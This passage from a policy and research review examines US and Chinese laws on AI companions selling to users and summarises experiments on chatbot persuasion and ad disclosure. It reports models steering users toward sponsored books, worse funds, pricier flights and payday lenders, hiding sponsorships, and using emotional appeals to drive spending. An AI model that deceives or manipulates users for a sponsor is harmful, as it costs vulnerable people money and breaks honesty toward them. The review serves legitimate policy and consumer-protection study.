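- The companion asks the girl to buy its own premium plan. The clause fits badly here, because the operator is itself the seller. The bill's general ban on advertising to minors might apply, but the bill doesn't define "advertise".

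The bill also partly covers hidden deals over training. According to its findings, chatbots may steer users because of "how the model was trained", and a developer that accepts a seller's money to add training examples has arguably modified the chatbot. But the prohibition depends on the developer knowing that a particular user is a minor, and a developer that only supplies models to other companies may never know this.

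Other parts of the bill would make selling to minors harder even without the advertising ban. A chatbot could draw only on what a minor had told it in the current session, which ends after 12 hours of inactivity or three days in total, unless a parent chooses a longer period of up to 30 days. It couldn't send unprompted messages, and the operator couldn't build a profile of the minor's personality. The companion therefore couldn't open a chat on Friday by reminding the girl what she said about her skin on Monday. Liu reports that senators argued over the memory limits at the committee meeting. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, wanted parents to be able to choose longer retention, because a chatbot that remembers is more useful for tasks like learning a language.

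Under the bill, an operator knows that a user is a minor if it has actual knowledge, or if that knowledge is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". Regulators would ask whether a reasonable person in the operator's position would have realised that the user was a minor. A girl's mention of her homework and her fifteenth birthday would probably be enough. The bill expressly doesn't require operators to verify ages or to collect age information they don't already gather. That protects adults' privacy, but it also gives operators a reason to avoid finding out which users are minors.

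A violation of the bill would count as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation for a first offence, which it usually can't do under Section 5. State attorneys general could also sue for damages or a court order. Markey's version let parents sue too, but EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee removed this right. States could keep or pass laws that protect users at least as well as the bill does.

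After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full Senate and the House. It will lapse if it hasn't passed both by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

### Washington's rule on paying to keep a relationship

Washington's HB 2225 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It deals mostly with a companion's appeals for money on its own behalf, a kind of selling that the financial-connection clause handles badly.

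The law applies to operators that know a user is a minor or that direct their companions at minors. They must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that draw the user into an emotional relationship or prolong one. The listed techniques include soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

A companion that tells a boy it will have to leave unless he buys it a virtual rose clearly falls within this clause. The paid face-cream recommendation almost certainly doesn't, because nobody told the girl she had to buy the cream to keep her companion. The wording leaves many cases between these open to interpretation. Replika's blurred selfie came with "I miss you", which is an emotional appeal, but the companion didn't say the friendship depended on a subscription. For minors, the law's separate rule on sexual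 content would cover that picture. An operator could probably sell a companion's new outfit for 200 coins as long as the companion stayed cheerful when the user refused.

The list isn't exhaustive, so a regulator could argue that some other sales pitch was a manipulative technique. The operator would reply that the pitch was meant to earn money and didn't prolong the relationship. It could also point out that the law requires only reasonable measures, so one bad message doesn't prove a violation.

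Breaking Washington's chatbot law counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law. The attorney general can seek up to $7,500 per violation, and people who lose money can also sue. The chatbot law covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship, which probably includes general assistants. It requires regular reminders to adults that the companion isn't human, but doesn't protect them from its requests for money.

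### Utah's law on therapy chatbots, and a bill that failed

Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, protects adults and minors. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims or a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition.

Such a chatbot may promote a specific product in conversation only if it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or deal behind it. The supplier may not use what someone writes to choose which product to advertise or how to present it. It also may not use what they write to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. A therapy chatbot could show the man who sleeps badly a mattress advertisement only if it would have shown the same one to a user who had written about a fear of flying.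 These rules remove most of the advantage of advertising in a therapeutic conversation without banning it. The state's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

A broader Utah bill, HB 438, would also have regulated companions. The version that the Utah Legislature (2026) printed in January would have barred operators from introducing paid content or sponsored product placements into conversations with minors, except for content that directly answered a minor's request for related information or advice. If the girl asked which cream to use, the companion could have given her a paid answer. This exception is large because she is most likely to act on a reply when she has directly asked for advice.

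By March, little of the ban remained. The last version of the bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), let operators show advertisements to anyone as long as they clearly identified them. It required a parent's consent for targeted advertising to minors, but took its definition of targeting from Utah's general privacy law, which covers only data gathered across unaffiliated websites and apps. An advertisement based on what the girl had told her companion wouldn't have counted as targeted. The definition suits ordinary websites, where the worry is that companies track people across the internet, but a companion's users reveal the most about themselves in the chat itself.

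The bill also covered only chatbots presented as primarily useful for companionship, which would have left out ChatGPT. An earlier version passed the House 68 to 1, but the bill failed in the Senate 12 to 15 on 5 March, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker.

### New York and California

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, seems to affect selling only indirectly. The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026), an AFP report, says that operators must verify ages and remove certain features for users under 18. A chatbot can't claim to a minor that it is human or feels emotions, suggest that they have a personal relationship, or frame its answers as personal opinions. Hochul added that chatbots would no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's emotional and physical health.

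Neither AFP nor The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group that lists the law's main prohibitions, mentions advertising. But the law bans much of what would make a companion good at selling. The companion couldn't tell the girl that it cares about her, that it loves the cream, or that it remembers how unhappy she was last month. A sponsored message that recommends the cream in a neutral voice might still be legal.

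The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that earlier companion laws mostly required "reasonable measures" against emotional manipulation, whereas New York prohibits certain features outright. The state attorney general enforces New York's law. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Tech:NYC, an industry group, gave tutoring and homework help as examples. A law that restricted only paid recommendations would avoid this objection, since a chatbot can tutor students without a sponsor.

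California's first companion law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and doesn't restrict selling. It requires operators to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, disclose that the chatbot is AI, and take further steps for known minors, such as reminding them to take breaks. A person harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 1119 replaces the rules for minors with much longer ones, most of which apply from July 2027. The new rules include limits on targeted advertising, but these deal with how an operator chooses an advertisement, so they may not stop a companion from recommending the same cream to all its teenage users.

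Two other parts of SB 1119 are relevant to selling. Before releasing a new companion to children, an operator must assess whether it could cause them certain kinds of harm, and Eichen and Leong list financial harm among them. An operator that designs a companion to ask for virtual gifts would have trouble leaving financial harm out of its assessment. The companion's long-term memory and push notifications must also be off by default. According to CalMatters (2026), public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue. Operators that keep minors out need only meet the rules on age checks. Some operators will probably choose that over audits and risk assessments.

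### China's rule against emotional traps

China's rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 that barred these services from leading users of any age into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". The draft also required operators to let guardians block a child's spending.

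The Chinese draft clause didn't mention advertising, but it would seem to cover a companion that tells a tired man it has been worrying about him and then sells him tea at three times the usual price. If the tea were good and fairly priced, an official would find it harder to call the purchase unreasonable. Markey's bill avoids this problem because its test is based on the money behind a recommendation, so nobody has to judge whether the purchase was sensible. The Chinese wording also gives officials wide discretion, the kind of vagueness the Reason Foundation complained about in Washington.

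### How many laws restrict advertising

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a project of the Future of Privacy Forum, covers 98 chatbot bills in 34 American states and three federal proposals. In late August 2026, its table of the most advanced bills listed 16 enacted laws. The table's advertising column covers any requirement about advertisements in chats, so a total would count Utah's labelling rule and Markey's ban as the same thing. The tracker also leaves out states' general privacy laws, some of which limit targeted advertising to minors.

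Utah's HB 452, Washington's HB 2225 and California's SB 1119 all restrict selling in some way, but none appears to contain an equivalent of the financial-connection clause. The table below compares the main texts, using the 2025 draft for China.

| Text and status | Users protected | Selling restricted | What the operator must know | Enforcement and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S. 4199** (federal), approved in committee in August 2026 | Under 18 | All advertising, and recommendations affected by a financial connection | That the user is a minor, or facts that imply it; no age check required | FTC, over $50,000 per violation; state attorneys general |
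| **Washington HB 2225**, in force from January 2027 | Under 18 | Requests for spending framed as necessary to keep the relationship | That the user is a minor, unless the companion is aimed at minors | Attorney general, up to $7,500 per violation; people who lose money |
| **Utah HB 452**, in force since May 2025 | Users of mental health chatbots, at any age | Unlabelled advertisements, and those based on what the user writes | Nothing about age | Division of Consumer Protection, up to $2,500 per violation |
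| **Utah HB 438**, last version, failed in March 2026 | All users of companions, with extra rules for minors | Unlabelled advertisements; targeted advertising to minors without parental consent | No knowledge required, but approved age checks protect the operator from liability under the rules for minors | Division of Consumer Protection, up to $2,500 per violation |
| **New York S9051B**, signed in October 2026 | Under 18 | Apparently none directly | Each user's age | Attorney general |
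| **California SB 243**, in force since January 2026 | All users of companions, with extra rules for minors | None | For the extra rules, that the user is a minor | Injured users, $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
| **California SB 1119**, mostly in force from July 2027 | Under 18 | Targeted advertising | Each user's age, or it must treat everyone as a minor | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
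| **China's rules**, in force since July 2026 | All users | "Emotional traps" that lead to unreasonable decisions | Nothing about age for this clause | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, from warnings to suspension of the service |

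## Whether chatbots can steer purchases, and whether labels help

Most laws that restrict selling by chatbots are based on the assumption that a paid chatbot can change what people buy. Utah's labelling rule also relies on people taking labels into account when they see them. Researchers have begun to test both assumptions, but mostly with shopping assistants and general chatbots rather than companions.

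### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The books cost $7.40 on average, and participants expected to receive the one they picked. The researchers' software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest, and someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

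One group used an ordinary search page. The other four talked to a chatbot that showed its suggestions in a swipeable row. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

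| Group | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | Put them at the top of each page, without a label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Put them first in the row, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Also tried to talk people into choosing them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | Did the same, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each book | 55.5% | 35.1% |
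| Chat, concealed persuasion | Tried to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone had little effect. The search group chose sponsored books at a rate the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance, and a chatbot that merely listed those books first did not raise the rate significantly above the search page's. People chose sponsored books much more often when the researchers told the same chatbot to persuade them. All five models were about equally persuasive.

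This suggests that lawmakers should worry more about what a companion says about products than about the order in which it lists them. If the man who sleeps badly asks for white-noise machines and gets five, the sponsor may gain little from being listed first unless the companion also praises its machine. However, participants could swipe through all the books in a few seconds. A companion that speaks aloud might name only one machine, and being first would then matter much more.

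The chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by praising them, using superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and rarely for the others. They also often explained why a sponsored book suited the reader's tastes. They almost never made plainly false claims, but they added caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books or described them in a bland line that gave no reason to read them. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of unsponsored ones.

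These put-downs predicted people's choices better than the praise did. Among the ways of promoting a book, only tailoring the pitch to the reader was clearly linked to success. The chatbots picked their own tactics in each conversation, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. A reader who was easy to persuade might also have prompted more put-downs from the chatbot. But the pattern is plausible. A companion could sell the sponsor's white-noise machine by mentioning that some people find its rival a little loud, which may be true and sounds like something a friend would say.

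Chatbots that had to hide their aim used fewer of these tactics and sold less, though still far more than placement did. An operator that pushes harder therefore risks more users noticing, but the risk seems modest because only 22% of people in the open persuasion group reported any bias. Those who did usually named the right books.

### A dollar or the book

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, since people who had been talked into a book kept it about as often as people who had chosen freely.

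That reading seems too favorable to the chatbots. In every group, more than 60% of people gave up a book worth several dollars for one dollar, so most of them can't have cared much about their choice, and people who don't care much are easier to steer. The result does show that the steered readers weren't unusually unhappy with their books, but not that any of them were keen.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book barely changed in the search group. It fell by about three percentage points in the group whose chatbot only listed sponsored books first, and by about five in each of the persuasion groups. Only about a third had kept their book at first, so five points is roughly one in seven of them. The drop was as large in the group with labels as in the others. Its members had read a warning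 and seen the labels throughout, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

The task took about eleven minutes and involved cheap books, and nobody had to spend their own money. Someone buying a $900 mattress would presumably look elsewhere before paying. The participants had also only just met the shopping bot, so the experiment didn't measure what a year of nightly conversation would add. On the other hand, a real advertiser would promote its books to the readers most likely to want them, whereas the promoted books here were chosen at random.

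More serious choices, such as investments, aren't necessarily safer from steering. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers who were paid to persuade had a significantly smaller effect. Nobody's savings were at stake, but the chatbot did steer participants to a worse product. The book experiment couldn't show this because its sponsored books were as good as the others. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) reported an earlier behavioural experiment, which also found that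 chatbots can shift what consumers prefer without consumers noticing.

### Labels on products

In the book experiment, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, because the researchers recruited only enough people to detect differences of about 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller one. A rough calculation from their standard errors puts the effect between a fall of 12.5 points and a rise of 1. They also ran the group without labels in January and the group with labels in February, so some of the difference could come from who signed up each time.

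A government defending a ban in court would want a clearer result. But even if labels really reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 12.5 points, nearly half of those who saw labels would still have chosen one, when only a fifth would have done so by chance. So this kind of label probably leaves most of the persuasion intact.

The detection score of 35% doesn't mean that two-thirds of people missed the labels, because someone who read every label but thought the chatbot's advice was fair would have reported no bias and scored zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many people saw that a book was sponsored but didn't connect this to how the chatbot was talking.

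The labels may also have been in the wrong place. They warned readers about the praise for a sponsored book, but much of the steering seems to have been in the remarks about the other books, which had no labels. Some chatbots even used the label to promote the sponsored book, by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Greubel and colleagues found no sign that disclosure helped. Their chatbot was just as influential when they presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

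Users may not notice a fainter label. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 Americans a chatbot and told them the study was about its personality. For some, the chatbot worked products into its replies, based on what it had learned about the user. Others got the same kind of replies with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner, and about half of them later said they hadn't noticed it. Most people who got advertisements noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary advice, including one who felt the chatbot "was just giving suggestions".

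People rated replies with unlabelled advertisements higher than replies without advertisements, and trusted the chatbot less when there was a label. This gives operators a reason to make labels easy to miss. The experiment was small, with only 58 people in the groups that had labels, and the label was a link in the corner, which is a poor design. The results are therefore better evidence about poor labels than good ones. Hardly anyone clicked the link, but more people asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. This suggests that a companion should at least have to answer honestly when a user asks who is paying.

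### Whether users mind

OpenAI has reported that advertising didn't affect trust in ChatGPT, and a similar result appears in at least one independent study. *Monetizing the Conversation* (Zhuang, Chen and Wan, 2026) describes two online experiments that varied the format and placement of a chatbot's advertisements. Adding advertisements did not lower satisfaction or trust. This is good news for companies that want to fund a free service with visible, separate advertisements.

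Its results are less reassuring for advertisements written into the answer, which left traces of the brand in people's memory even though few could consciously recognise it. The researchers call for stricter disclosure rules to prevent deception. People can't resent an advertisement they haven't noticed, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is steering them. In the book experiment, too, the chatbot groups were happier with the experience than the search group, but no more confident that they had chosen the right book.

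Labelling an advertisement also changes where people prefer to see it. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed the same short advertisement before, early in, late in or after the chatbot's answer in 258 conversations. It collected 18,576 judgments from people who compared two versions at a time, some with a "Sponsored" marker and some without. Adding the marker shifted people's preferred position towards the end of the answer, roughly where OpenAI already puts its advertisements.

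The more visible advertisement positions tended to be less popular, so advertisers and users favor different placements. Every version in the comparison included an advertisement, so the results can't show whether people wanted one at all. The comparison also measured which advertisement people would rather click on, not whether they would click.

### Explaining what the chatbot is trying to do

The best evidence that disclosure can work comes from politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot used facts and evidence and was told to hide that it was trying to persuade. The researchers measured each person's support for the policy before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 to 100.

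With no disclosure, support rose by 12.6 points. With a prominent "AI-generated" label, it rose by 13.1 points, which is about the same. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, how it would argue, and the requirement that it conceal its purpose. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. These people also argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative.

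The first label failed even though almost everyone remembered it, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group knew this, including the group without a label. California and Washington require companions to disclose that they are AI, but these notices will probably do little to weaken a sales pitch.

The fuller disclosure gave people something to be suspicious about. For the herbal tea, the equivalent would be to tell the tired man that a tea company is paying, and that the operator has told the companion to bring up the tea whenever he mentions being tired and to make this sound like concern. That reveals far more than the words "Paid promotion" above a message, and few operators would volunteer it.

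Even so, it is unclear how much of the effect would carry over to selling. People may be more wary of a political campaign than of a tea company or a companion they like. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the disclosure's different parts, and the instruction to conceal may have been the most damning. An operator that labelled its recommendations honestly would have no such instruction to reveal, so its disclosure might work less well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to a warning they see repeatedly, which would be a particular problem for someone who talks to a companion every evening.

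A disclosure might also change what people think of a companion without changing how they feel about it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Again, a basic notice that it was an AI had no measurable effect. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their interest in using it again. But people still felt just as understood, validated and cared for, and the warnings had little effect on how much its advice swayed them.

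This experiment may be the closest to a companion user's situation, although it wasn't about products. If selling works the same way, the tired man could read the label, decide that his companion isn't entirely objective, and buy the tea anyway because the companion still seems to care about him.

### Whether software can spot what users miss

Software can already find some advertisements that people overlook. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, note that detectors can identify with high accuracy advertising text inserted into a chatbot's answer, but that researchers haven't shown the same for subtler framing. A detector might therefore catch a glowing paragraph about the sponsored white-noise machine and miss a lukewarm one about its rival. Users would struggle to recognise the lukewarm paragraph as steering because they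 see only one answer and don't know what the chatbot would have said without the sponsor's money.

Qiu and Mei also found that, as of May 2026, the major chatbots that carried ads labelled them and kept them visibly separate from the answer. Unlike most, Microsoft's Copilot also has an "ad voice" below the answer that explains how the ad relates to the conversation. The persuasion experiments therefore mostly test a practice that the large companies haven't said they use. They are evidence about what would happen if a large company started doing it, or if a small companion app did it quietly.

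### What models do with a hint from the operator

The chatbots in the book experiment were told to persuade, but operators may not need to be so direct. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but left the decision to it. When a simulated customer asked for a flight, the available options were a cheap one and a sponsored one that cost about twice as much.

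Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about half, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models released since then may behave differently. But the prompt was only a suggestion, so an operator could probably get more sponsored sales with a firmer instruction.

On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The richer customers could better afford it, but they got nothing for the extra money. Some models also recommended it to customers who had only enough for the cheap flight. A companion would often know much more about its user's finances than these models did, because people tell it about problems such as paying the rent.

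In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they mentioned a sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more warmly than the one the customer wanted, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship either. An operator that wants its chatbot to disclose payment evidently can't assume the model will do it unprompted.

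Telling a model to put the customer first didn't reliably solve the problem. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though the drop wasn't always large enough. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, sometimes in over 90% of trials. It isn't clear why. An operator that promises to put users first should test whether its instruction has the opposite effect.

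### Asking for a table

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models from the original study. The main result held up. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because both teams used another AI model to classify many of the replies. When Maier and colleagues had three models grade the same replies from the open-weight models, the share counted as recommending the sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the grader. Their first attempt produced 4.7% because the grading model ran out of space before it could answer.

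They also tried a new approach, letting the customer push back. In one version, the customer asked the chatbot, in roughly two dozen words, to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. On GPT-4o, one of the OpenAI models, an instruction from the operator to act only for the customer was much less effective, lowering the rate from 45% to 26%.

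The title gives the table most of the credit, but the request also told the chatbot to choose the cheapest flight. A request for the cheapest flight without a table did almost as well, at 2.4% for the open-weight models. Choosing the cheapest is an easy rule for two similar flights, but it is much less useful for a mattress or a face cream, where the cheapest may not be the best and the chatbot can still slant the comparison.

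People also have to know to ask. Maier and colleagues think schools could teach this, and it would be cheap to try. But asking suits someone who is already shopping. A man who tells his companion that he is tired hasn't asked for a product, so he has no reason to request a table of teas before it suggests one.

The most worrying results concern payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. Wu and colleagues had a simulated user in serious financial trouble ask models for advice. They used a system prompt to instruct the models to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders in more than 60% of trials. In the replication, the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200.

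The replication counted any reply that contained certain names or phrases, including "payday loan", so it would have counted a warning against such loans as promoting them. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support that estimate. They didn't test whether asking for a table would help here, but they argue that it wouldn't, because someone in financial distress can't compare offers. They also argue that only the model's own safety training can protect such a user. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of trials, which shows that a model can refuse.

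## Whether attachment makes people easier to sell to

The readers whom a chatbot talked into a sponsored book had started using it only minutes earlier. If chatbots can persuade new users this way, lawmakers have a reason to regulate paid persuasion by all chatbots, including general assistants. The case for a stricter rule for AI companions also depends on whether a year of talking to one makes a person easier to sell to.

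A direct test would keep the product and the pitch the same and vary only the bond between buyer and speaker. Hardly anyone seems to have done this, even with television characters, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### The Flintstones and the Smurfs

Dale Kunkel ran the best-known experiment on host-selling for his doctoral dissertation, *Children's understanding of television advertising* (1984), and published the main results in *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (1988). He showed each of 152 children in Los Angeles one of four videotapes. Seventy-two were 4 or 5 years old and 80 were 7 or 8. Each tape had an 11-minute cartoon, a short announcement that the show would be right back, and a 30-second cereal commercial.

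Fred Flintstone and Barney promoted Fruity Pebbles in one commercial, and the Smurfs promoted Smurfberry Crunch in the other. On the host-selling tapes, the same characters appeared in the cartoon and the commercial. For the normal tapes, Kunkel swapped the commercials, so each one followed the other characters' cartoon.

Interviewers then gave each child five pictures, one from the commercial, and asked the child to use them to retell the cartoon's story. They held up the picture from the commercial and asked whether it was part of the show, a commercial or something else. They also asked how much the child would like the cereal and whether the child would ask for it at the shop.

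| Measure | Ages 4–5, normal | Ages 4–5, host-selling | Ages 7–8, normal | Ages 7–8, host-selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the commercial from the story when retelling it | 31% | 24% | 64% | 42% |
| Recognised the commercial when asked directly | 91% | 76% | 97% | 85% |
| Liking for the cereal (1 to 5) | 4.94 | 4.57 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ask their mother for it (1 to 4) | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.18 | 3.66 |

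Host-selling made both age groups worse at recognising the commercial. It also seemed to make the older children, but not the younger ones, keener on the cereal. The younger children rated the cereal 4.94 out of 5 with the normal tapes, so their score had almost no room to rise.

The increase among the older children is fairly weak evidence. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the rise in liking, by itself, could be chance, and that the rise in willingness to ask is barely statistically significant. When the children chose between three cereals, 67% of the host-selling group and 62% of the normal group picked the advertised one, a difference too small to mean much.

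The design also doesn't fit the question about companions well. A famous character sold the cereal on every tape, so a child who adored Fred saw him recommend Fruity Pebbles whichever cartoon came first. Kunkel changed only the cartoon, to test whether host-selling blurs the line between programme and advertisement. That is closer to the FCC's reason for restricting program-length commercials than to its worry that host-selling exploits a child's trust.

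Wilson and Weiss (1992), in *Developmental differences in children's reactions to a toy advertisement*, ran a similar test with girls aged 4 to 11. Some saw a toy advertisement with a cartoon based on the toy, and others saw it with an unrelated cartoon. The related cartoon made girls aged 4 to 6 worse at recognising the advertisement and understanding its purpose, but it didn't make any age group want the toy more. Both experiments found that young children get confused, but their results differ on whether the confusion makes children want the product more.

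A ban on product recommendations to young children may not need evidence about attachment. *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues, 2004) reviewed the research for the American Psychological Association. It concluded that most children under 7 or 8 don't realise that commercials are trying to persuade them, and recommended restricting advertising to children that young. A six-year-old has this problem with any chatbot that is paid to recommend products, even one she has never used. The finding doesn't show whether lonely adults need more protection from a companion than from a shopping bot.

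### Characters that children know

A better way to look for the effect of a bond is to compare a character children know with one they don't. Researchers have come closest to this in studies of food.

*The impact on dietary outcomes of licensed and brand equity characters* (Packer, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 20 studies of characters that promote unhealthy food to children. In a pooled analysis of five that compared packets with and without a character, children rated the food's taste 0.27 standard deviations higher when the packet had one. This is a small effect. A randomly chosen child who saw the character would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen child who didn't roughly 58% of the time, compared with 50% if characters had no effect.

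For characters borrowed from films and television, the average effect was similar, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Even a clear effect would show only that packets with a character sell better than plain ones, and an unfamiliar cartoon character might work just as well.

Two of the studies in the review also included an unfamiliar character. In Belgium, researchers showed 57 six- and seven-year-olds pictures of chocolate and cookies with either Kabouter Plop, a gnome from children's television, or a garden gnome they had never seen. Both gnomes increased how often the children said they would ask for the food, but Plop increased it more. In an American study of 343 children aged 2 to 6, the children preferred food with a *Sesame Street* sticker to food with a sticker of a character they didn't know.

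These two studies come closer than Kunkel's to testing attachment, because they changed the character and kept the food the same. But a child can recognise Plop without being especially fond of him, and people often prefer familiar things. The children also gave opinions about pictures of food and didn't buy anything. Packer and colleagues found no study that followed children over a longer period.

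### Influencers and their followers

Adults also form parasocial relationships, which are one-sided bonds with media figures or characters who do not know them. For example, a viewer may feel attached to a YouTuber she has followed for years. An AI companion answers its user, so the user's bond with it may be stronger.

*Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) combined 1,531 results from 251 papers and found that people's attitudes and intentions to buy depend on the influencer, the follower and the post. It classes an intention to buy as "non-transactional", which is sensible, because people can say they would buy a lipstick and never buy it.

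*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social media influencers*, which covers 135 experiments, found that small and medium-sized influencers were better at getting people to engage with posts, but large ones had more effect on intentions to buy. This suggests that closeness isn't the main thing that sells products, since small influencers can reply to their followers and might be expected to do better if it were. It is only a hint, because the number of followers is a poor measure of closeness when millions of people can each feel that they know a star.

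Surveys that only ask followers how close they feel to an influencer and what they would buy can't show whether closeness leads people to buy. A woman who loves make-up is likely to follow a make-up influencer, feel close to her, and buy a lot of make-up, even if the closeness caused none of the purchases.

*Disclosing Influencer Marketing on YouTube to Children* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2020) is more useful for the debate over labels. In the study, 112 Dutch children aged 8 to 12 watched a short video in which Enzo Knol, a popular YouTuber, cooked one brand of fish sticks. About half of the children first saw a ten-second notice that the brand was paying him. The children then answered six questions about their bond with Knol, such as whether they wanted to be like him and would be sorry if he stopped making videos.

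Only 48% of the children who saw the notice could correctly recall what it said. Those who could were better at recognising that the video was meant to sell fish sticks. This understanding was associated with a lower opinion of the brand among children with a weak or moderate bond, but not among those with a strong bond, who may have known about the payment and forgiven it. Similarly, a tired man might read the label on his companion's herbal tea recommendation and trust the tea anyway.

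But understanding the video's purpose made the children want fish sticks for dinner less by about the same amount, however strong their bond with Knol. The researchers looked for an influence of the bond in nine combinations of understanding and response, and found it in one, by a narrow margin. Nearly 60% of the children said they never or almost never watched Knol, so the experiment included few devoted fans. The researchers also measured the bond rather than creating it, so the attached children may have differed from the others in other ways.

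Boerman and van Reijmersdal cite an earlier experiment that found a similar result in adults. A disclosure in a sponsored episode of *The Oprah Winfrey Show* made some viewers less willing to accept Oprah Winfrey's claims about the product, but not those who found her highly credible. Credibility is different from affection, but someone who has confided in a companion for a year may well find it credible and feel affection for it.

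So attachment might reduce the effect of ad labels, which would weaken the case for relying on labels alone. The evidence is thin, and none of it shows that labels stop working altogether for attached users.

### Bonds with computers

People treated computers a little like people long before AI companions existed. Figueroa describes experiments from the 1990s in which users treated two voices from the same machine as two individuals, and one voice on two machines as the same individual, even though they knew they were dealing with computers. In 2000 the marketing scholar Youngme Moon reported that people revealed more intimate information to a computer if it first told them something about itself and worked up to the personal questions.

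Moon's finding suggests how a companion could learn what to sell a user and when. If it says it has "had a rough day," the user may describe his own. However, getting people to talk about themselves is easier than getting them to buy something. Someone might tell a computer about his divorce and still ignore the products it recommends.

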